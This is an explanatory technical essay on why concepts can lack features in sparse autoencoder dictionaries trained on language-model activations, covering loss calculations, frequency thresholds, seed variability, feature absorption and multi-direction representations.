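# Concepts missing from sparse autoencoder dictionaries, and what an empty search shows

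## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does it mean for a concept to have no feature in it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can read. Each part is called a feature, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. After training, people label the features, with labels such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". A dictionary can lack a feature for something the model knows. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary they had built for the model.

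What follows from a search that finds nothing depends on how the dictionary came about, so the construction comes first.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because this took less compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

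A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. Most work on SAEs therefore assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen". On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions. If concepts 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, with another term for each further concept present.

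A vector of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. In the models studied in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), n is below 5,000, but language models deal with far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a model can represent many more concepts if their directions overlap slightly. They call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours. If each concept is rare, its neighbours are seldom active at the same time, so there is little interference.

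They showed this in a tiny network that had to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always active, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity (each concept absent four times in five), it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates the result in terms of the overlap between directions, which grows from slight to substantial as the network packs in more concepts.

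It is an assumption that real models work the same way. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises from networks this small, and Engels and colleagues cite circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models that do not fit the idea of one direction per concept. Nearly everything about SAEs still depends on that idea.

### The autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to learn the set. Write x for an activation. The SAE computes

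f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the following as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, f(x), has one entry per feature, which is the strength with which that feature is active. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to get x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, and the first term of the loss is its squared length. S is a penalty for using features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

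Three versions are common:

- L1 charges for the summed strength of the active features, with the side effect that it pushes the strengths below their proper values.
- TopK makes no charge; it keeps the K strongest features on each token and sets the others to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, and charges for the number of features left active.

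The loss has no term for concepts. A feature is worth including if it reduces squared error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a proxy for what they want, which is features people can interpret. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and uses them to explain which features the training objective can leave in the reconstruction error. One condition is that an optimal feature never turns on *only* while another is active. Suppose that a model represented Camden only when it also represented London. An optimal dictionary could not then have one feature for London and another for Camden, as a person would expect. It would have to divide the two between features differently, however cleanly the model itself separated them.

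### Size and quality

The width of an SAE is the number of features it has at the start of training. Many of these features end up dead, meaning they don't activate on any input, and the rest are live. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't activate on any token in a sample of ten million. Width can therefore overstate the number of live features, and the gap widens as dictionaries grow. The table compares Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs with three JumpReLU SAEs from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which cover layer 12 of the small model Gemma 2 2B and have about 40 features active per token. The last column is the number of live features, calculated as width multiplied by the live share.

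| Model | Width | Live share | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 98% | about 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 65% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 35% | about 12 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 75.9% | about 3,100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 52.2% | about 8,600 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 27.0% | about 17,700 |

In the Gemma case a sixteenfold increase in width bought fewer than six times as many live features.

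Two more numbers describe how well an SAE works. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. For the Claude dictionaries, it was under 300 out of millions of features. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the variance of the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of 0.35 or less.

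Engels and colleagues attribute only part of an SAE's error to features it has yet to learn, so an FVU of 0.35 does not mean that 35% of the concepts are missing. FVU is an average over tokens, so a concept that appears on one token in a million can be missing without noticeably changing it. It also doesn't measure whether the lost part mattered to the model. Lieberum and colleagues therefore prefer, as their main measure, to put the rebuilt activations back into the running model and record how much worse it predicts the next token. This is better, but it is still an average, so an SAE can score well on either measure and still have no feature for a particular borough.

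### The text an SAE learns from

To train an SAE, researchers run a finished language model over a large body of text, record its activations and fit the SAE to the recordings, leaving the language model unchanged. This text need not match the text the language model was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their Gemma 2 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens of the kind of text Google had used to pretrain the previous generation, Gemma 1. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) used one billion tokens from FineWeb, a public dataset, for SAEs on the same Gemma 2 2B model.

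The mismatch was larger for Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model that Anthropic trained further to act as an assistant after pretraining it on general text. The text used to train its SAEs resembled parts of the pretraining data and contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for the later Gemma 3 models, where every SAE for a pretrained model has a counterpart tuned further for the chat model.

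Evidence is mixed on how much it matters when an SAE is applied to data unlike its training data. Dorrell finds that real SAEs satisfy his optimality conditions on the data they were trained on and increasingly fail them as the test data grow more distant. But Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature, from an SAE trained only on text, also activates on pictures of the bridge. So once an SAE has learned a feature, that feature can activate on data very different from the training text. The choice of training text more directly affects whether the SAE learns the feature at all.

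### Labels and searches

Training an SAE produces features that are numbered but not named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a useful distinction between features and concepts. A feature is a numerical value that the SAE computes, and a concept is a quality, described in ordinary language, that a text may or may not have. A label is a claim that a particular feature tracks a particular concept.

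Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking what they have in common. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so they give a language model some passages with high activation and some with low, and ask it to name the concept that the high ones share. To score the label, a language model marks whether the concept appears in further passages, and the researchers measure how well those marks agree with the feature's real activations.

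A first guess at what a feature represents often needs correcting. Templeton and colleagues interpreted one feature in their smallest dictionary as representing errors in code. It activated on a misspelled variable in a Python program, which could suggest a typo detector. But it did not activate on typos in English prose, and it also activated on division by zero.

They mostly checked whether the concept is present when the feature is active, and for strong activations it reliably was. They found it hard to measure at scale whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. A search depends on this second property, because the person searching starts with the concept.

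The simplest search is to write a prompt about the concept and see which features are most active on it. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features were for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks. More often the top features concern punctuation or grammar. Researchers can filter these out by using a set of prompts, keeping the features active on all of them, and discarding any that are also active on unrelated prompts. Templeton and colleagues also looked at features with directions close to that of a feature they had already found, and ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's next word.

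To test coverage of whole categories, such as the boroughs, they gave the model a short phrase naming each concept, took the five most active features on the last token, had Claude write an explanation of each feature, and asked a human rater whether any explanation singled out the concept. The search is empty when none does.

### Four situations behind an empty search

**The model lacks the concept.** This is the most natural reading of an empty search, and the only one of the four that is about the model. But an SAE of this kind covers a single layer, and a concept missing there can be present elsewhere in the same model. For some of their prompts, Templeton and colleagues suspected that most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer they had studied.

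**The model has the concept, but training produced no feature for it.** The dictionary may have been too small. For example, the two larger Claude dictionaries contain a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Chance also plays a part. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same SAE twice on the same model and data might yield different concepts. If so, a concept missing after one run may appear after the next.

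**Several features carry the concept jointly.** Templeton and colleagues imagine a dictionary with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Together they identify New York City, but a search for a New York City feature would find nothing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the model represents a concept along a curved surface and each feature covers a patch of it. Someone who inspects these features one at a time will find no meaning in them, or a spurious one. This geometry could also explain why dictionaries differ between training runs without any of them being wrong, since many sets of patches can cover the same surface equally well.

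**A search can miss a feature that exists.** Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and found a feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, among the five that mattered most to the correct answer. Ranked by activation strength across the prompt, the Lakers feature was 70th and the California feature was 97th, so a search that checked only the five most active features would have missed both. The example is somewhat unfair to that method, because a search for the Lakers feature would use a prompt that names the team, but many concepts of interest can't simply be named in a prompt.

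Whether a concept counts as missing can also depend on the rater's judgement. Under the borough procedure, a feature explained as "mentions of mid-20th century physicists" did not count as a feature for Richard Feynman. Templeton and colleagues say it would have only just counted if the explanation had added "especially Richard Feynman".

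## Why do rare concepts get no feature?

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary because of the training loss. An SAE has a fixed number of features, so a concept gets its own only if that lowers the loss more than another use of the same feature would. In a simple case, we can calculate the reduction in loss exactly.

### What one feature is worth

The L1 version of the loss, which Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet, is squared reconstruction error plus λ times the summed strength of the active features. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength m, along a direction perpendicular to those of all other features, and that the encoder detects it without mistakes.

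If the SAE has no feature for the concept, its reconstruction misses a piece of length m on each of those tokens, which costs m². If it has one, active at strength f, the missing piece shrinks to m − f and the penalty adds λf. The cost on each of those tokens is then

(m − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = m − λ/2. Even the best possible feature is therefore λ/2 too weak, an effect that Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, call feature shrinkage. With this value of f the cost comes to λm − λ²/4, so the feature saves

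m² − λm + λ²/4 = (m − λ/2)²

on each token where the concept appears. Averaged over all tokens, the gain is

p(m − λ/2)²

If m is λ/2 or less, the best strength is zero and the feature gains nothing.

Whether a concept clears the λ/2 cutoff depends only on how strongly the model represents it, not on how often it appears. In practice the cutoff is probably low. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, after rescaling activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude 3 Sonnet's number of dimensions, but in a model with 4,096, a typical activation would have length 64, and the cutoff of 2.5 would be about 4% of that.

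Above the cutoff, the gain is positive however small p is, so every concept there would be worth a feature if features and training text were unlimited. But a real dictionary has a limited number of features, and one used for a rare concept can't be used for something else that might reduce the loss more.

With λ = 1, a strong concept (m = 10) competes for a feature with a weak but common pattern of syntax (m = 2).

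| Candidate | Strength | Frequency | Gain, in millionths | Occurrences in 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare concept | 10 | 1 token in 10 million | about 9 | 40 |
| Syntax pattern | 2 | 1 token in 1,000 | 2,250 | 400,000 |
| Same concept, more common | 10 | 1 token in 10,000 | about 9,025 | 40,000 |

Per occurrence, a feature for the concept lowers the loss 40 times as much as a feature for the syntax pattern (90.25 against 2.25). But the pattern appears 10,000 times as often, so its feature lowers the loss 250 times as much overall. The two features would lower the loss equally if the concept appeared in about one token in 40,000. At one in 10,000, the concept's feature would lower it four times as much as the pattern's.

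In other types of SAE, the gain is still proportional to the concept's frequency p. A JumpReLU SAE has a fixed penalty λ for each active feature, so the gain becomes p(m² − λ). A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it allows only K active features per token, so a feature for the concept displaces the weakest of them. If the displaced feature had strength s, the gain is p(m² − s²).

### Too few examples to learn from

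The formula describes the best possible dictionary for the data, but training also has to find it. A feature begins as a roughly arbitrary direction, and training adjusts it in small steps on the tokens where it is active. Four hundred million tokens contain the rare concept 40 times and the common version 40,000 times, and 40 examples may be too few to form a feature even where one would lower the loss.

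Researchers train SAEs on very different amounts of text. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would occur about five times in the 50 million tokens that Brzozowski and Chung used for their main SAEs, and 400 to 1,600 times in the 4 to 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope.

Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE has to see a concept some fixed number of times before it learns a feature, the text needed to learn N features grows in proportion to N. The compute for training an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so ten times as many features would need about ten times as much text and a hundred times as much compute. When they tested how to divide compute for the lowest loss, the best number of features grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. Dividing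 compute this way gives each feature slightly less text as dictionaries get bigger, while rare concepts need more text.

### The feature completeness study

The best direct evidence on frequency comes from the study that produced the London boroughs figure. Templeton and colleagues used their search (the five most active features, machine-written explanations and a human rater) to see how completely their three dictionaries covered familiar categories.

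In the largest dictionary, the search found features for 60% of London's 32 boroughs and found none for the other 13 or so, although Claude could name tens of streets in many of the boroughs.

To see which concepts go missing, the researchers took four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose concepts that have an unambiguous one-word name and vary widely in how often people write about them. They then counted how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the text used to train the SAEs. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, and elements mentioned rarely or not at all had none. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and concepts needed to appear about equally often to get a feature in all four categories.

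They found that, in each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that is a little rarer than one token in 12 million. For the smallest, with about one million, it is a little rarer than one in a million. When they plotted the chance of having a feature against frequency multiplied by the number of live features, the three dictionaries fell on nearly the same S-shaped curve.

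The gain formula plausibly explains the rule. If all concepts have about the same strength, the gain depends only on frequency, and the best dictionary of N features covers the N most frequent concepts. Under Zipf's law, a common pattern in language, the nth most frequent item is about 1/n times as frequent as the most frequent one. If concepts follow this law, the last concept to get a feature has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues mention the link to Zipf's law as speculation. The gain formula would also explain why the curve slopes rather than having a sharp step, since concepts differ in strength and the gain is proportional to strength squared. A concept twice as strong can be about four times as rare and still get a feature.

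By this rule, the concept in the worked example, which appears once in 10 million tokens, would have a slightly better than even chance of having a feature in the largest Claude dictionary and a poor chance in the other two. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need something like a billion live features, which would take a dictionary nearly three billion features wide even if the live share stayed at the largest dictionary's 35%.

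The frequency counts are rough because the researchers searched for each concept's name with a space on either side, which for "lead" also counts the verb. The search for features can also miss one that exists, so the 60% may be a little low. Neither problem would easily produce the same curve for three dictionaries and four categories.

Templeton and colleagues themselves raise a more serious problem. Because the SAEs' training text resembled Claude's pretraining text, a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other, and they could not tell which of the two mattered. In the formula, the SAE's text determines p, while the model's own training has already fixed m. A model that has read little about a borough might represent it only faintly, which would lower the gain through m however often the borough appeared in the SAE's text.

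Training the SAE on text that mentions the concept more often can help if p is the problem. If m is the problem, that text has to make up for a weak representation, and below the cutoff it cannot help. To tell which is the problem, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the SAE's training text, as a later experiment on refusal in chat models did.

### Do wider dictionaries fix the problem?

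A wider dictionary can cover concepts that a narrower one missed, but it also uses some of its extra features to divide up concepts the narrower one already covered, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest Claude dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven, each for something more specific. In contrast, the earthquake features that appeared only in the two larger dictionaries cover a subject that had no feature before.

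Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, told the two apart with a method they call SAE stitching. They take a feature from a wide SAE and add it to a narrow one trained on the same activations. If the narrow SAE's reconstruction error falls, the feature has supplied missing information. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for two features that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For the small model GPT-2, they classed a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the narrower SAE was below 0.7.

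They compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features and found that 879 of the features in the wider one resembled at least one feature in the narrower one, while the other 657 were new. One of the new features was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the narrower SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On tokens where this feature was active, the narrower SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The wider SAE's error also rose on those tokens, but by half as much.

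These dictionaries are so small that even a phrase as common as "make sure" gets a feature only after the dictionary is widened. Further widening reduced the error less and less. Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs at eight widths, each double the previous one, from 768 to 98,304 features. The first doubling lowered the squared error from 2.72 to 2.22, and the last lowered it from 1.21 to 1.14. They tested no dictionary close to the size of Claude's, so their count of new features can't simply be extrapolated to dictionaries with millions of features.

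Training can lower the loss by splitting concepts that already have features, even when many other concepts have none. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, describe the same shapes with only one active at a time. This sparser description lowers the loss, although the dictionary covers no new concepts.

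The gain formula shows when a feature for a common pair of concepts reduces the loss more than a feature for a rare concept. Let "blue" and "square" each have strength 10, at right angles, with λ = 1. On a blue square, two separate features each reduce the loss by 90.25, or 180.5 together. A single "blue square" feature points halfway between them and has strength √200, or about 14.1, so it reduces the loss by (14.1 − 0.5)², or about 186.1. Adding it to a dictionary that already has both separate features therefore reduces the loss by another 5.6 on every blue square. A new feature for a rare concept of strength 10 would reduce the loss by 90.25 on each token where that concept appears. The combined feature still gives the larger total reduction if blue squares are more than about 16 times as common as the rare concept. Language has many common pairs of common concepts, and each pair competes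 with rare concepts for the next feature.

Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in real dictionaries. Some features in their wider SAEs each resembled several features in the narrower one. They also trained a small SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE with 49,152 features, to see whether those directions broke down into simpler parts. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Across the whole dictionary, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

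Whether a combination like "Einstein" should count as a new concept is partly a matter of taste. A narrower dictionary could already describe him as a famous German scientist, but a separate feature is useful to someone searching for Einstein, so splitting isn't always a waste. It mostly helps with concepts that combine common things, though, and a rare concept that doesn't resemble anything in the dictionary still needs a wider dictionary to get a feature.

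### Luck of the draw

Two SAEs of the same width, trained on the same text, can also differ in which concepts they have features for. An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same tokens in the same order, varying only the seed. They then matched the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize the average similarity, and counted a matched pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions.

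Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 features each, trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, an average of 35% of each one's features had no match in the other eight. That is about 11,500 features per SAE, or roughly 103,000 across all nine, about three times as many as a single dictionary holds.

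Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One run had a feature for the abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model tested it on new passages, well above the average of 0.72. Its best match in the pairing was a feature in the other run for single characters inside longer words, with a similarity of 0.10. Someone searching the second dictionary for this kind of citation might well have found nothing, only because the two runs used different seeds.

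Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the least frequently active in only one, though with many exceptions. Overlap between the SAEs fell with wider dictionaries and rose with longer training. We would expect both results if features for rare things were the least consistent across SAEs, since a wider dictionary covers more rare material and longer training provides more examples of it. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more with each other than TopK SAEs did.

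The S-shaped curve in the Claude study fits with this. For many concepts near the threshold, adding a feature would reduce the loss by almost the same amount, so which of them get features hardly affects the loss. Small accidents early in training could decide which ones do. If so, a second run with a new seed would be worth trying for a concept close to the threshold, but would waste compute for one a hundred times rarer.

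More recent work suggests that the disagreement between seeds is shallower than it looks from these numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a similar feature turned up in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the dictionaries were smaller and the test for a match was looser.

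The researchers called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly tracked surface details of text. Automatic explanations used the word "substring" for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones. Switching off unstable features also damaged the reconstruction much less than switching off stable ones, even with four times as many switched off to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active.

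Gerasimov and colleagues also looked at the directions of the unstable features. Individual features differ from run to run, but together they cover much the same region of activation space each time. Each seed divides that region differently. If a concept lies there, every run captures some of the activity that represents it, but only some runs happen to represent it with a single feature.

That is reassuring about the activity, but it doesn't help someone searching feature by feature. It also concerns fairly common patterns. The unstable features were active on about one token in 560 (0.18%) on average, thousands of times more often than a typical text mentions a particular London borough. By the rule from the Claude study, a dictionary of 16,384 features would rarely have features for anything much rarer than one token in 16,000. So these results don't show how much seeds matter for rare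 concepts. Paulo and Belrose found that the least active features recur least, which suggests that seeds matter more for such concepts.

### Concepts that always appear together

Even a common concept can get no feature if it never appears without some other concept. For example, the London borough of Barking and Dagenham is named after two towns. Suppose that, in all the text used to train an SAE, every activation that represents Barking also represents Dagenham, in the same proportion. The two directions then always add up to the same combined direction, so a single feature along it reconstructs all of those activations, and nothing in them distinguishes the two towns.

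Zhao (2026) states in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if two features of the model always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Letting their proportions vary doesn't solve the problem, because the activations then spread over part of a plane, and many different pairs of directions reconstruct them equally well. Most of those pairs match neither Barking nor Dagenham.

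The sparsity penalty, which is meant to decide between such alternatives, favors the wrong one. The calculation is the same as for the blue square. With two concepts of strength 10 and λ = 1, one merged feature lowers the loss by 186.1 per token, while two separate features lower it by 180.5. Merging also leaves a feature free for something else.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) derives a classic result about when a dictionary has only one correct answer, apart from the order and scale of its features. Suppose at most s concepts are active at once. The answer is unique if any 2s of the concept directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others, and if the data cover every combination of up to s concepts. Two concepts that always occur together violate the second condition, because neither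 ever appears alone. Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual setup for SAEs doesn't impose these conditions and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Ordinary text is unlikely to meet the second condition, because dozens of concepts are active on each token and most of the possible combinations never occur in anything people have written.

In practice few pairs of concepts are completely inseparable, and Barking does sometimes appear without Dagenham. Suppose the SAE has the merged feature, and Barking appears alone on a small fraction q of tokens. The merged feature's direction is halfway towards Barking's, so it already captures part of the activity on those tokens and saves about 43 on each. A separate feature for Barking would save 90.25, so adding one gains about 47q. The gain therefore depends on how often the concept appears *without* its companion. If a town appears on one token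 in 10,000, but without the other town on only one in 10 million, a separate feature for it is worth about half as much as a feature for a concept that appears on one token in 10 million altogether.

A wider dictionary can pick up a concept that is merely rare, though this has drawbacks. If two concepts always appear together in the training text, neither extra width nor more text of the same kind will help. The SAE needs text in which one concept appears without the other, or some information beyond the activations, such as labels that mark which of the two is present.

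## Where does a concept without its own feature end up?

Every activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has no feature for Camden, whatever the activation contains about Camden is still in the reconstruction, the error, or partly in each. Any part in the reconstruction appears under the labels of other features, while any part in the error is unlabeled.

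### Concepts described by a combination of features

Templeton and colleagues give New York City as an example of a concept without its own feature. A feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state together identify the city, so the reconstruction still contains information about it.

A thousand features for kinds of place make 499,500 pairs, so a dictionary can use combinations to distinguish far more places than it has features. But interpreting a pair takes outside knowledge. Buffalo is also a city in New York state and not a capital, so the two features identify New York City only if the first stays off for a city of Buffalo's size.

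How much of the concept the reconstruction keeps depends on how the model represents it. Suppose the activation on a mention of New York City consists only of the two general directions, each with strength 10. Leaving shrinkage aside, two features then reconstruct it completely, and the only loss is that the concept is less convenient to search for. Now suppose the model also has a direction specific to New York City, at right angles to the other two, with strength 6. The squared length of the activation is 100 + 100 + 36 = 236, and the two features account for 200 of it. The remaining 36, about 15%, goes into the error, and it is the only part specific to New York City.

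The search that Templeton and colleagues used for the boroughs would miss the concept in both cases, since the rater judged the explanation of one feature at a time. Detecting a combination takes labelled examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used them for a concept that is easy to label, the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to recognise a concept in a model's activations. They then trained probes on only k SAE features, raising k by one each time. If a second feature makes the probe much more accurate, the two features probably share the concept.

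In an SAE on the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, the second feature helped a lot for the letter L. One feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase l and the other on tokens starting with a capital L. For the letter N, one feature did nearly as well as several. Unlike the New York pair, the L features are alternatives: the concept is present when either is active. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless because both features are easy to find and label.

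### General concepts absorbed into specific ones

The same study's main result is a less obvious way to lose a concept, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. It affects pairs in which a specific concept always implies a general one, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

They first produced it in artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The data contained four concepts, each with its own direction at right angles to the others and a strength of 1 whenever it was present. The first was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features, trained on 100 million of these artificial activations, recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that the second concept occurred only when the first did. The SAE's first feature still pointed in the right direction, but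 it stopped activating whenever the second concept was present. The second feature now pointed along the sum of the two concepts. Because the second concept was present in a fifth of the cases of the first, more general concept, the first feature missed a fifth of the cases it should have detected.

The sparsity penalty explains the change. On a token with both concepts, two separate features have strengths that add up to 2, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature along the combined direction reconstructs the token just as well with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The calculation resembles the earlier one for blue squares, but the "blue square" feature took up an extra place in the dictionary. Here the specific concept already has a feature, and turning its direction towards the general concept takes up no more space. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption always lowers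 the loss in this setting. Other types of SAE have the same incentive. With absorption, the JumpReLU penalty counts one active feature instead of two, and a TopK SAE has one of its K places freed.

Absorption was especially easy in the artificial data because the concepts had fixed strengths, so the second feature always supplied the right amount of the first concept. In a real model the strengths vary, so merging two concepts makes the reconstruction somewhat worse. Chanin and colleagues therefore looked for absorption in real SAEs, mostly those Lieberum and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B.

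An SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 3 had a feature that seemed to track tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most cases and raises few false alarms, was 0.81. But the feature didn't activate on the token "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe for the first letter classified it correctly. Instead, a feature for variants of the word "short" was active. Its cosine similarity to the probe's "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as strong as the main feature is when active, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

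To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers set the "short" feature to zero. The model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. When they removed the component along the probe's direction from the feature's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. The information that "short" starts with S had been passing through a feature whose label suggests it is about one word.

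For a wider survey, they counted a token as a case of absorption when the features that normally track a letter were all inactive, the probe still classified the token correctly, and one other feature, slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. They think this count is too low because it leaves out cases where several features absorb the concept together or where the main feature is only weakened. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

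First letters are an unusual concept, chosen because they are easy to label, and the rates for them may not carry over to something like refusal. But the mechanism needs only a general concept and a specific one that implies it, and most of what people search for belongs to some such hierarchy. A person who looks for "London borough" by prompting with "Camden" may find a feature for Camden and none for boroughs, although the dictionary has a borough feature that is active on Lewisham. If every token that represents the general concept also represents a specific concept with its own feature, the general concept needs no feature, because its direction can be spread over the specific ones. Widening the dictionary is therefore an unreliable fix, since it can add a Camden feature that stops the borough feature from activating on Camden.

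### Concepts that need more than one direction

The usual assumption that each concept has one direction fits New York City and "starts with S", but not circular representations such as those in the Mistral and Llama models.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at the right and the week running anticlockwise. The circle lies in a plane, so four features pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every day exactly, with at most two active at a time. Tuesday is 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up", and Wednesday is 0.97 of "up" plus 0.22 of "left". None of the four features stands for a day. The "up" feature is active on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and "down" is active on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, so someone could reasonably label them "midweek" and "the weekend". The "weekend" label would even score well on new text,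 although the model in this example has no separate concept of the weekend. A search for a "Tuesday" feature would find nothing, even though the features reconstruct Tuesday exactly.

A wider dictionary might represent the days of the week better. The L1 penalty increases with the total strength of the active features, which for Tuesday is 1.40 under the four-feature scheme and 1 with a feature of its own, so seven features, one per day, lower the loss. The search for "Tuesday" then succeeds, but there is still no feature for the day of the week in general. For a concept that varies continuously, such as the time of day, no number of features represents it exactly. Each additional feature covers a narrower stretch of the curve and reduces the error a little more. A few common concepts of this kind could take up many features that would otherwise have gone to concepts with none.

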